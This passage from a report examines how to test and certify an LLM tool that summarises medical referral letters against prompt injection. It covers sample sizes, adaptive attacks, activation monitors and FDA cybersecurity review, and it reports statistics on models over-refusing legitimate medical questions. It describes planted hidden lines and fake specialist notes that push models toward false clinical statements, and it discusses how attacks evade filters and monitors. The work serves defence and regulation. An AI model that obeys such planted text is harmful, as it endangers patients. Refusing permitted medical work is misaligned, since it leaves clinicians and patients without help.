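If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the risk of at least one successful injection over 100 attempts is still 9.5%. Keeping that risk below 5% requires a rate of at most about 0.05% per attempt, and showing this would take 5,841 trials with no successful injection. If all 582 of the benchmark's indirect attacks failed, the result would support an upper limit of only about 0.5%.

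Real attempts don't follow this formula exactly. Gray Swan, a security company, found that a single strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, however often the attacker tried.

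A larger problem is that the sample-size formula assumes attacks are random draws from the tester's collection, whereas an attacker may search for weaknesses. Suppose the example tool handles every kind of letter correctly except scans with a table in the footer, which make up 1% of the test letters. If it always fails on those scans, its failure rate on randomly drawn letters is 1%, but an attacker who discovers the weakness and sends only such scans succeeds every time. The commentary *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* describes a US government experiment in which the best standard attack worked 11% of the time and the best adaptive attack, one adjusted to the system it faced, worked 81% of the time.

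An average can hide weak cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker had a 1.0% chance overall of succeeding within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The chance was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other software tools. The maker of the example tool should set a separate limit for each route by which outside text arrives, because passing 3,000 tests with portal messages doesn't measure the risk from hidden text in PDFs.

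Even within one route, testers invent the test letters. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless there is some reason to link the two. Kaur compared two widely used public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary use, so the benchmark attacks may still resemble real ones. Checking that would take a large public collection of real hostile traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

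### What counts as one trial

Since new letters are expensive to write and running a model is cheap, a manufacturer might reach 300 trials by writing 30 letters and running each ten times. These are not 300 independent trials, because repeats of one case tend to agree, as in the consultation experiment. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per letter and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike those runs are. With ten runs and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 5.5, so 300 runs carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. A clean result then supports a limit of roughly 5%, not 1%. If every run of a letter gives the same result, ρ is 1 and the manufacturer has 30 trials. The same correction applies to letters that share a template, so 300 letters from ten templates may be worth much less than 300.

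Some repetition is still worthwhile, because LLM output varies from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of one model matched the majority result of 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. Using three runs raised the agreement to 95%. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of how often a given prompt fails settled after about 20 to 50 runs. For the example tool, a sensible plan would be to test thousands of different letters three times each and count a letter as a failure if any of its runs fails.

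Kaur argues that when a human expert sends 100 probes, adjusting each in light of the last, they count as one trial because the probes depend on each other. A second trial would need a new expert starting from nothing. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence, provided the testers know how often such a campaign succeeds against a vulnerable tool. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign breaks vulnerable models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, a failure cuts the odds that a model is vulnerable by a factor of nine. If it breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, a failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Few developers report the success rate against vulnerable systems, but the maker of the example tool could estimate it by giving the same experts a copy with its defences switched off.

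### Leaks

A test also loses value when the model has been trained on it. LLM developers train on enormous amounts of public text, and MedQA and PubMedQA have been public for years. MPIB is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where anyone who fills in a form gets immediate access. The planted passages in its indirect cases are blanked out, but the file that restores them is in the same repository. An honest manufacturer could still get an inflated score because the supplier of its foundation model had trained on a copy.

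The team kept variants of the same source question from appearing in both the training and test portions. But all the attack templates appear in both, so a model trained on the training portion would already have seen the templates used in the test. The team acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to unfamiliar kinds of attack, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

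Keeping test attacks secret helps, but they still become outdated. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models from a public competition run by Gray Swan. They published the test software but withheld nearly all of the attack texts, offering instead to run the full benchmark for others on request. They also plan new competitions every quarter. Refreshing a test can change a model's score. In July 2026, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September, with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks in the set, Anthropic put the figure at 4.8%, so a certificate quoting the July figure would have been out of date within weeks.

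### Honest letters

A tool that refused to process any letter would score perfectly against injection, so the test must also count over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. In MPIB's results, the combined defence reduced Meditron-70B's rate of severe harm under indirect attack from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised its refusals of plain medical questions from 16.0% to 33.6%. Qwen-2.5-72B refused at most 3.8% of these questions under any defence.

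*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA, 20.0% of PubMedQA and 99.4% of a set of rare disease cases, whereas the three other models tested refused at most 0.4% of any set. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, but its score was 79.7% with refusals counted as errors. Since the injection benchmark also draws on MedQA and PubMedQA, a model that refuses this often could get a low harm rate there partly by not answering.

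Most models refuse far less. In *HealMed* (2026), four commercial models explicitly refused between 0 and 0.44% of open medical questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) paired harmful instructions with harmless ones for 72 models and found no significant correlation between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a tool is safer because it refuses legitimate requests.

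For the example tool, a summary that leaves out a real change may be a more dangerous error than a refusal. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes a similar error in models that answer a question about cancer treatment but label a recommendation unsupported when it deserved a specialist's review. Heart clinics do write to say that a patient should stop an anticoagulant, perhaps because of bleeding, and that sentence looks much like the planted one. A tool that learned to ignore every such sentence would resist the attack but leave a bleeding patient on the drug. The test set therefore needs pairs of letters, one with a genuine instruction from the clinic and one with a hidden line that imitates it.

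A pass mark for each route into the example tool might then look like this, with every limit at 95% confidence:

| What the test counts | Limit | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile letters that lead to a dangerous summary or proposal | 0.1% | None in 2,995 |
| Hostile letters that change the output in any way the attacker wanted | 1% | At most 20 in the same 2,995 |
| Honest letters that the tool refuses or from which it omits a real change | 5% | At most 38 in 1,000 |

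The limits are judgments about acceptable risk, and a cardiologist might reasonably want a stricter limit for honest letters about anticoagulants. The limits determine the number of trials.

### Who writes the test and who keeps it

The cheapest arrangement is for the manufacturer to write and hold the test set. The manufacturer knows which PDF software the tool uses and what local referral letters look like, and it can run the test again after every change. But it can also tune the tool to its own test letters, knowingly or not, and leave out letters the tool handles badly. Publishing the test plan beforehand prevents some of this, but it doesn't help a reviewer compare two products whose makers wrote different tests.

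An independent laboratory can keep its attacks secret and use them on many products. Collecting them can take a lot of work. In Gray Swan's competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts for a prize pool of $40,000, across 41 scenarios that had to be built separately. Few of those scenarios were medical, and a clinical version would need doctors to write and judge the letters. The laboratory's customers are also the companies it tests. In Gray Swan's case, AI developers helped sponsor the competition, and several of their employees co-authored the paper. Secrecy also means that a manufacturer whose product fails learns little about what to fix.

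If the regulator holds the set, every product faces the same test, and the tester doesn't depend on manufacturers for income. Public bodies have some experience of this. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked on the competition with Britain's AI Security Institute, and Dziemian and colleagues gave both the full attack data. Neither approves medical devices, however. The FDA does, and it has proposed elements for such benchmarks, but it would need staff to write new attacks continually. If a single national test changed slowly, manufacturers across the industry would also learn to pass the same questions.

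Whoever holds the test set has to limit retakes. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 299-trial test about one time in twenty. If its maker could take ten fresh versions of the test and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be 40%, and feedback from each failure would raise that chance further. The tester therefore has to record every attempt and show them all to the reviewer.

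The most workable arrangement is probably to split the responsibilities. The manufacturer would write its own letters for development and disclose them, a laboratory would run a secret set that it renews regularly, and the regulator would set the limits and see the raw results. This costs more than any single option, and the laboratory would still test only the attacks its staff had thought of.

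## Defences and how far tests of them can be trusted

A manufacturer whose tool fails a test like the one above has four kinds of defence. It can pick a foundation model that its developer trained to ignore embedded instructions. It can add filters that inspect incoming text, or monitors that watch the model. It can require a clinician to approve the output, or it can design the product so that outside text cannot affect the product's actions. Three studies from 2026 tested defences on medical systems, and the results depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

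### Checking a record's judgments against its findings

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) attacked two medical multi-agent research systems, in which LLM agents with clinical roles discuss a case and reach a joint decision. MedAgents has a group of specialist agents discuss each case until they agree, while MDAgents gives a case to one agent or a team, depending on the case's complexity. The study ran both systems on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and also tested each model alone.

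The attacker could add one passage to the end of the patient's record, as someone who controlled a third-party tool or a retrieved document might, but could not change the question, the answer options or the agents' instructions, or see the agents' messages to each other. The main test used 591 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, and each passage was written to steer the model toward a wrong answer picked at random. Two of the eight kinds of passage contained instructions to the model. The other six used persuasion, such as a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists. One such note made MDAgents recommend reassurance for a newborn exposed to HIV who needed preventive treatment.

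Voting among agents can correct one agent's mistake, but in this test every agent read the same planted passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and in almost two thirds with one.

The defence builds on a surprising result. When a system had followed a planted passage, the researchers showed the same model the passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84–89% of these records. The defence therefore runs after the system has made its decision, in four steps:

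1. A small LLM labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or a test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis, a recommendation or an instruction.
2. A larger LLM checks whether any of the judgments supports the system's decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger LLM checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's decision.
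4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

Without the first step, a planted passage can serve as evidence for itself. With that step removed, the note from the invented specialist team reached its target in 33–40% of cases, compared with 10% under the full defence.

Sakib and colleagues define attack success as the share of correctly answered cases that switch to the attacker's answer. They report accuracy only for cases without an attack, but the two figures together give an estimate of accuracy under attack:

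accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

The estimate ignores answers that change in other ways. Each cell below gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

| System | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Estimated accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 90.9%, 90.5% | 28.7%, 4.1% | 65%, 87% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 89.3%, 89.0% | 26.8%, 3.7% | 65%, 86% |
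| MedAgents with Qwen | 90.4%, 90.0% | 21.7%, 4.2% | 71%, 86% |
| Llama alone | 83.2%, 82.9% | 52.2%, 5.6% | 40%, 78% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 81.4%, 81.2% | 60.9%, 7.4% | 32%, 75% |

The defence worked less well on MPIB's indirect attacks, where it reduced the share of harmful answers given by MDAgents with Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%. That result is more relevant to the example tool because the tool, like the tested systems, writes free text about outside documents.

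On records with no added text, the defence intervened about 1% of the time and changed 0.2% of correct answers. It costs about $2 per 1,000 records. But exam questions contain few notes from other doctors, so the researchers also added true notes that supported the right answer. With a true note, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen on MedQA rose from 89% to 98%, and the defence lowered it to 93%. On the hardest question set, accuracy was 37% without a note, 83% with a true one and 52% once the defence had run. The defence keeps a judgment only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to delete notes containing information the model lacks, which is often what makes a specialist's letter valuable. If the heart clinic advises stopping the anticoagulant without explaining why, the defence might delete the advice.

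The defence also accepts findings without checking them. Its labelling rules class completed events, such as starting a drug last month, as findings. If an attacker planted a line recording the anticoagulant as already stopped, it would probably count as a finding too, and so go unchecked. Sakib and colleagues say false findings have to be caught at the source of the data.

Published defences have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks. This one held up better than most, though the tests were small. On 100 cases with Qwen, attacks designed around one step of the defence succeeded 3–14% of the time. An attacker who saw the system's answer and could revise the passage up to five times succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. That attacker knew nothing about the defence, and the study did not test one who both knew about it and could make repeated attempts.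 Someone who posts a letter to a clinic wouldn't normally see the tool's output, but someone with an account on the same product could practise on it first. David C advises developers to log inputs, outputs and failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts may show up in the logs.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Foundation model developers generate many injections and train the model to continue with the user's request when it encounters one. Google DeepMind (2025) did this for Gemini, using an automated attacker that planted instructions meant to obtain sensitive information, and reported a lower attack success rate with little effect on normal tasks. OpenAI built a similar attacker, GPT-Red, and rewarded it for finding successful attacks.

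The resulting attack success rates are low. In OpenAI's August 2026 figures for the three GPT-5.6 models, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks generated by GPT-Red succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, so these figures already describe older models. That month, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

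The maker of the example tool can't simply copy one of these numbers into its submission. OpenAI's percentages are shares of attack attempts in its own test environments, where instructions arrive in emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and replies from software tools. TechRepublic notes that they are not the probability of a breach in a real product. They also don't measure clinical harm or cover the code that extracts text from a PDF for the model.

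A more basic problem is that these tests mostly measure whether a model obeys planted instructions. Sakib and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection. The most explicit instruction attack succeeded 61.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 99.6% against ordinary Llama. The note from the invented specialists succeeded 51.6% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 44.9% against ordinary Llama. Across all eight attacks, the success rates were 48.9% and 52.2%. Without an attack, Meta-SecAlign was less accurate than ordinary Llama, at 76.5% compared with 83.2%, and inside MDAgents the gap was wider, at 61.9% compared with 81.4%. Commercial models are probably much better at resisting instructions than Meta-SecAlign, but a low success rate for instruction attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist false clinical statements that contain no instruction.

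### Filters and monitors

In the MedQA tests, PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, caught every passage that gave the model an instruction but none that tried to persuade it. It also blocks the whole record when it flags a passage, so a patient whose letter is flagged gets no summary. PromptArmor, which asks an LLM to find and remove injected text, was the strongest of the existing defences, but it still left attack success at 10–24% and flagged none of the planted passages from MPIB. David C is wary of any filter that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can always reword them.

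Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, instead examined an LLM's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. A second model, trained for the task, described these activations in plain language. An LLM judge then read the description and decided whether the first model was following a concealed instruction. These descriptions differ from the reasoning that some models write out before answering, which an attacker's text can influence directly. The judge never saw the original letter or image, so a planted line couldn't reach it by that route.

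The main test used Gemma-3-27B, 50 real discharge summaries and 19 medical images. Some attacks made the model leave diagnoses out of a summary, and others made it promote a particular blood pressure drug. The planted text was either a fake style guide or a forged system instruction that imitated the model's control markers. The table gives the share of attacks on the discharge summaries that the judge flagged.

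| Attack on discharge summaries | Flagged from the activations | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, fake style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Omit diagnoses, forged instruction | 90% | 2% |
| Promote a drug, fake style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Promote a drug, forged instruction | 14% | 0% |

The attack in the last row was the most successful, with the model recommending the drug in all 50 cases, and the monitor did worst against it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor flagged this attack in 6 of 50 cases, as often as it flagged clean letters in the same task. The monitor detected omissions easily on Llama too, at rates of 98–100%.

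On Gemma, the monitor raised one false alarm in 50 clean summaries for each task. At that rate, a clinic that processed 200 letters a day would get about four false alerts daily, which staff could handle if real attacks were common enough to keep them paying attention. The judge's instructions listed the categories of attack in the experiment, and the experiment did not include attacks built to evade the monitor. The method needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out their models usually don't provide. The maker of the example tool would have to switch to an open model or persuade its supplier to run the monitor.

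### Approval by a clinician

In the same experiment, two physicians, a resident and a board-certified specialist, reviewed 234 of the answers and marked any that looked manipulated. They flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses. In one case, the clean summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one was a short, fluent reassurance that mentioned no disease. The physicians did much better with drug promotion in the image cases, flagging 87% of answers under one form of attack and 74% under the other. Many of those answers cited an institutional prescribing note, which revealed the manipulation.

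The physicians saw only the answers, without the letters or images. A doctor with the letter open would surely have noticed more often that a cancer was missing from the answer. But a clinician with twenty more letters to read is closer to the physicians' position, because she is relying on the summary to avoid reading the original.

Developers of general-purpose assistants also rely on user approval. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, which covers Gemini 2.5, lists user confirmation as one of five layers of defence used in addition to the model's training. Confirmation works better for some decisions than others. A user can tell at once that something is wrong when an assistant is about to email a stranger, but a clinician may not notice an injected "stop anticoagulant, per cardiology" because clinicians regularly read sentences like it.

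### Denying outside text any power over actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful safety guarantees with current models. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), they propose restricting agents so that any untrusted text they read cannot trigger actions with harmful side effects. David C endorses a similar rule, that an LLM processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. A heart clinic can send advice but can't edit another clinic's medication list, so a tool reading the heart clinic's letter shouldn't be able to edit the list either.

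CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, enforces this kind of separation with ordinary code. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one LLM sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls any outside tools. A separate LLM reads the untrusted text and returns values, such as a drug name. The interpreter stores each value with labels recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The LLM that writes the plan never reads the letter, so a planted line can't change the plan.

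According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL suits companies that can't retrain their foundation model, because it adds its protection outside the model. The paper also warns that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible handling of data makes plans difficult to check before they run and rules out strong guarantees about where information flows.

In a clinic, this design could stop a letter from making the tool send records to an outsider, open another patient's chart or change the medication list without approval. It can't ensure that the summary is true. When the tool summarises a referral, sorts referrals by urgency, drafts a reply to a patient or extracts medication changes, outside text has to determine the output. If the hidden line says that the anticoagulant has been stopped, the second LLM may return "stopped" as the value, and the interpreter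 will label it as coming from the letter and pass it on. The design also doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the letter asks for, such as ordering whichever tests a specialist recommends, because the planning LLM has to write its plan without access to the letter's contents.

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured this gap in an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. The original version gave one agent every tool and assembled its prompt from data that a logged-in user could alter in transit. The redesign built prompts on the server, divided the work among specialised agents, limited each agent to a list of permitted tools and added a detector for suspicious text. Kearns ran both versions on five small commercial models, with synthetic patients and 500 attack trials. The table covers the attacks Kearns tried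 on both versions.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per version | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through free text in the patient's record | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved X-ray records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Trigger unintended tool use | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

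No attack on the redesign disclosed a patient's record. In six of the seven tool-use trials that the redesign fixed, the model still followed the injection and tried to make the forbidden call, but the list of permitted tools blocked it. The redesign had almost no effect on attacks that targeted the diagnosis through text in the patient's record, because the agent that wrote the report was supposed to use that text. Two planted notes, written as if by a physician, succeeded against every model in both versions of the product. The detector rejected only 2 of the 20 scenarios that used the patient's record, and both were crude commands to override earlier instructions.

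The redesign also raised report accuracy from 72.5% to 86.5%, though regular reports took 7 to 22 seconds longer. Kearns wrote the attacks and the detector, scored the results alone and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results. The original version was also unusually weak, so a well-built product would gain less from the same changes. These choices would be more likely to exaggerate the redesign's benefits than to hide them, so its failure to protect the diagnosis is no less convincing.

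Kearns suggests not relying on the LLM for clinical values. The Covid-19 application already runs a conventional image classifier. Ordinary code could write the classifier's result into the report after the LLM has finished, then flag any sentence that contradicts it. Kearns has not tested this. UpDoc, the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model, keeps its dose calculator separate from the model. The example tool has no equivalent source for the anticoagulant, because the letter is the only evidence of what the heart clinic decided. Its maker could require confirmation through another channel, such as a phone call to the clinic, before the tool proposes stopping any drug on a short list.

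### What a reviewer could verify

| Defence | What a reviewer can verify | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Which model version the product uses, and how the finished product scored on a secret test set | How it will respond to new attacks, or to a new version of the model |
| Filter or monitor | Its version and alarm threshold, the share of test attacks it catches and the share of honest letters it blocks | Whether it will catch attacks with different wording |
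| Clinician's approval | That the code makes no change without approval, and how many planted errors clinicians catch in a trial | Whether busy clinicians will catch as many after a year of good drafts |
| Restricted design | Which actions outside text can reach, by inspecting the code and its permissions | Whether the text the clinician reads is true |

The restricted design is the only one whose main claim holds for attacks nobody has thought of yet. Kearns's zero successes in 25 tool-use trials would, by themselves, be compatible with a true success rate of about 11%. A reviewer can learn much more, without thousands of trials, by reading the list of permitted tools and confirming that the code enforces it. The evidence for the other three defences comes mostly from samples, so it is subject to the limits on sample size and test design that apply to any pass mark.

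David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls LLMs inherently confusable and says prompt injection will remain a risk that no product can fully eliminate. He advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and limit the damage, and warns buyers to beware of vendors who claim to stop it. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

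That last piece of advice doesn't have to apply to a whole product. The maker of the example tool could keep the summaries and the proposals for low-risk drugs but leave anticoagulants out of the proposals. A clinician who wanted to stop an anticoagulant would have to open the original letter and make the change herself.

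## United States: the FDA's premarket cybersecurity review

In the United States, a manufacturer must explain its defences to the FDA in the cybersecurity part of the premarket submission before it can sell the tool. A statute requires some of this material, and a 60-page FDA guidance document recommends the rest. Neither text mentions prompt injection, so whether a submission addresses it depends on how the manufacturer and the reviewer apply general wording about threats, vulnerabilities and tests.

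### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software validated, installed or authorised by the device's sponsor (the company that submits it for review), can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

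Under the FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the second condition applies broadly. A device with a USB port meets it, because someone could use the port to connect the device even if the sponsor didn't intend that. The example tool clearly meets the condition, because it sends the text of every letter to another company's foundation model.

The sponsor of a cyber device has four duties:

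- Submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities that emerge after sale, with a procedure for coordinated disclosure, meaning an agreed way for outsiders to report flaws and for the company to publish them.
- Maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and release updates and patches after sale.
- Provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.
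- Meet any further requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

These four duties apply to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions and to two rarer routes. The FDA may require any information it needs to check compliance, but Congress did not include a security test in any of the duties.

A sponsor that leaves out a required item may not get a full review. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) reported that on 1 October 2023 the FDA would add section 524B to the "refuse to accept" checklist it uses to screen submissions before the full review. Until then, the agency generally intended to work with sponsors rather than refuse submissions for such omissions alone, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. According to *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*, a guide by the security vendor Blue Goat Cyber, the FDA now puts a submission on hold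 at technical screening if statutory information is missing, and usually raises other gaps later in the review.

A submission can also fail because its cybersecurity content is weak. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The agency may ask for more performance data, and if the response is inadequate, it would probably find the device not substantially equivalent to the older device used for comparison, which would rule out clearance through the 510(k) route. After sale, the statute prohibits a manufacturer from failing to maintain its security processes or release the required patches.

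### Which parts are law

The guidance is not binding. In it, "should" means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. Device makers must, however, follow the FDA's quality rules, which since 2 February 2026 have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. The table shows which parts of a cyber device's file fall under the statute, the quality rules and the guidance.

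| Part of the file | What the law requires | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and risk assessment | A documented risk management process | Submitting both, with the scoring method and acceptance criteria |
| Architecture views | Design plans and records | Submitting at least four kinds of view |
| SBOM | The list itself | A machine-readable format, with each component's level of support and end-of-support date |
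| Security testing | Design verification and validation | Fuzz tests, penetration tests and several others, with reports |
| Plan for vulnerabilities after sale | The plan itself | Named staff, sources of information, test intervals and timelines |
| Labelling | Adequate directions for use, and nothing false or misleading | Specific security information for users |

The quality rules add less than they appear to in the table, because the FDA does not judge compliance with them when it decides whether a 510(k) device is substantially equivalent. In the 510(k) route, the most common one to market, the reviewer mainly has the documents the manufacturer chose to submit.

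### Security objectives

The FDA intends to assess each device against five objectives: authenticity, authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to receive secure and timely updates. The FDA mentions artificial intelligence only once in the guidance, where it states that these objectives generally apply to devices containing AI.

Authenticity means proof that information came from a known and trusted source and that nobody altered it on the way. If the heart clinic signed its letters cryptographically, the example tool could detect a line added in transit. But if someone had tampered with the clinic's own template, the signature on the finished letter would still be valid. The FDA notes in an appendix that cryptographic schemes verify the integrity of data but not its validity. It also recommends checking that outside data is well formed and complies with the expected specification.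 This check works for a blood pressure reading, but no specification exists for what a cardiologist may write in a letter.

Authorisation is more useful. The FDA recommends giving each user and function only the access it needs so that, for example, an attacker who has obtained a patient's login still cannot change a medication dose. The same reasoning applies to text the tool reads. In a good file for the example tool, the manufacturer would state that nothing in a letter can change the medication list, that only a logged-in clinician's approval can, and that ordinary code enforces this.

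The false summary is harder to classify. The closest heading is integrity, which the FDA treats as part of authenticity and defines to include information being accurate and complete. A summary that wrongly reports a stopped anticoagulant fails that definition, so a manufacturer that wants to address the problem can do so under integrity.

### The threat model

The FDA recommends a threat model that covers the whole system, including suppliers and connected products, and states its assumptions. It gives the example of assuming that hospital networks are hostile, with an adversary who controls the network and can alter, drop and replay the data crossing it. It offers no similar assumption about the contents of documents. A manufacturer could follow the example, encrypt every connection, and still trust whatever a referral letter contains.

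A good file would add the missing assumption. The entry for referral letters might read:

> Anyone who writes, edits or forwards a letter may be hostile and may put text in it that clinicians cannot see. The attacker does not need an account on the tool or any knowledge of the model. The text may make the model report that a drug has been stopped, leave a diagnosis out of the summary, or copy the planted text into the patient's record, where other tools will read it. The manufacturer assumes that the attacker can practise the attack on another copy of the product.

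The entry should also cover accidents, such as a leftover sentence from a teaching document that tells the reader what to conclude. The FDA allows for these by writing "threat surface" where security engineers often write "attack surface", reasoning that a threat need not be an attack to endanger a device.

### Risk by exploitability

Safety engineers usually weigh how probable a failure is against how much harm it would do. The FDA considers this unsuitable for attacks, because neither past data nor modelling can show how likely an incident is. It recommends assessing exploitability, meaning how easily and by what technical means someone could use a weakness, and keeping this assessment separate from the safety one. For the example tool, the difficulty is easy to see in a formula:

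dangerous proposals per year = hostile letters received × share of them that succeed

A test with planted letters can estimate the second factor, but nobody can forecast the first. An attack success rate of 0.1% is therefore evidence about exploitability and does not give the probability that a patient will be harmed.

The manufacturer can then either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a milder assessment. In the worst case, an attacker keeps sending letters until one works, so a 0.1% attack success rate gives little protection. The controls would have to act after the model has produced its output, for example code that prevents the tool from proposing to stop an anticoagulant. To justify a milder assessment, the manufacturer might argue that the attacker cannot see the tool's output and needs to know which patients take which drugs. That argument is reasonable if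 the attacker has a grudge against one patient, but weaker if the attacker tampers with a template and doesn't care who is hurt.

The FDA also expects a weakness that a penetration tester can exploit before sale to become easier for attackers to exploit as the device ages, and it recommends setting acceptance criteria that account for the product's whole life. A limit that the example tool barely meets at launch is therefore a poor choice.

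### Architecture views

Architecture views are diagrams with explanatory text that show how the parts of a system connect and where its trust boundaries lie. The FDA recommends at least four kinds.

The global system view covers every connection, which for the example tool would include the patient portal, the fax or email gateway for letters, the software that extracts text from PDFs, the clinic's record system and the supplier's servers. The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that could injure many people at once, such as the tampered template. If the template reached 500 patients taking an anticoagulant, and each letter independently had a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous proposal, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. But the letters would not be independent because they share a template, so the attack would be more likely to fail in almost all of them or succeed in most.

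The updatability view traces the path that new software takes to the device. In the FDA's example, a company sends updates from its own server to equipment in a clinic. For the example tool, the most important update may be a change the supplier makes to the foundation model, which may reach the product without passing through the manufacturer. Security use case views follow particular functions, and the example tool needs one for reading a letter and another for approving a change.

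The FDA suggests stating whether each communication path carries data, code or commands, which a conventional product can do. In the example tool, the letter travels as data and the manufacturer would naturally label it that way, but the model may follow it as a command once it enters the prompt. An accurate diagram would mark the letter as data before the prompt and as possible commands from there on. It would also mark the model's output as untrusted until code or a clinician has checked it, which puts a trust boundary after the model as well as at the edge of the network.

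### Components and suppliers

The SBOM for the example tool would list components such as its PDF library, database and connector to the record system. For each component, the FDA recommends stating whether the supplier still maintains it and when support ends, along with all known vulnerabilities and how the manufacturer found and controlled them. The FDA also wants manufacturers to design out any vulnerability listed in the federal government's catalogue of those that attackers already exploit.

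The PDF library fits this scheme well, since somebody can find a flaw in one version and fix it in the next, but the foundation model fits poorly. The model runs on the supplier's computers and the manufacturer never installs it, so it is debatable whether it is a component of the device or part of a "related system". A reviewer also learns little about injection from the model's name and version, because the weakness is common to LLMs in general and a newer version may resist familiar attacks but fail on others.

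The FDA recommends that manufacturers retain control of source code for the life of the device, through backups or by leaving a copy with an independent party. If licences prevent this, it asks for a plan to update or replace the component. ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to control their suppliers, so the maker of the example tool has a legal reason to negotiate terms. A good file would include a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice before any change and gives the manufacturer the supplier's injection test results. It would also name a second model that the manufacturer has already tested with the same letters. A supplier may refuse some of these terms to a small company, which should then record the refusal in the file and treat unannounced model changes as a risk.

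### Security testing

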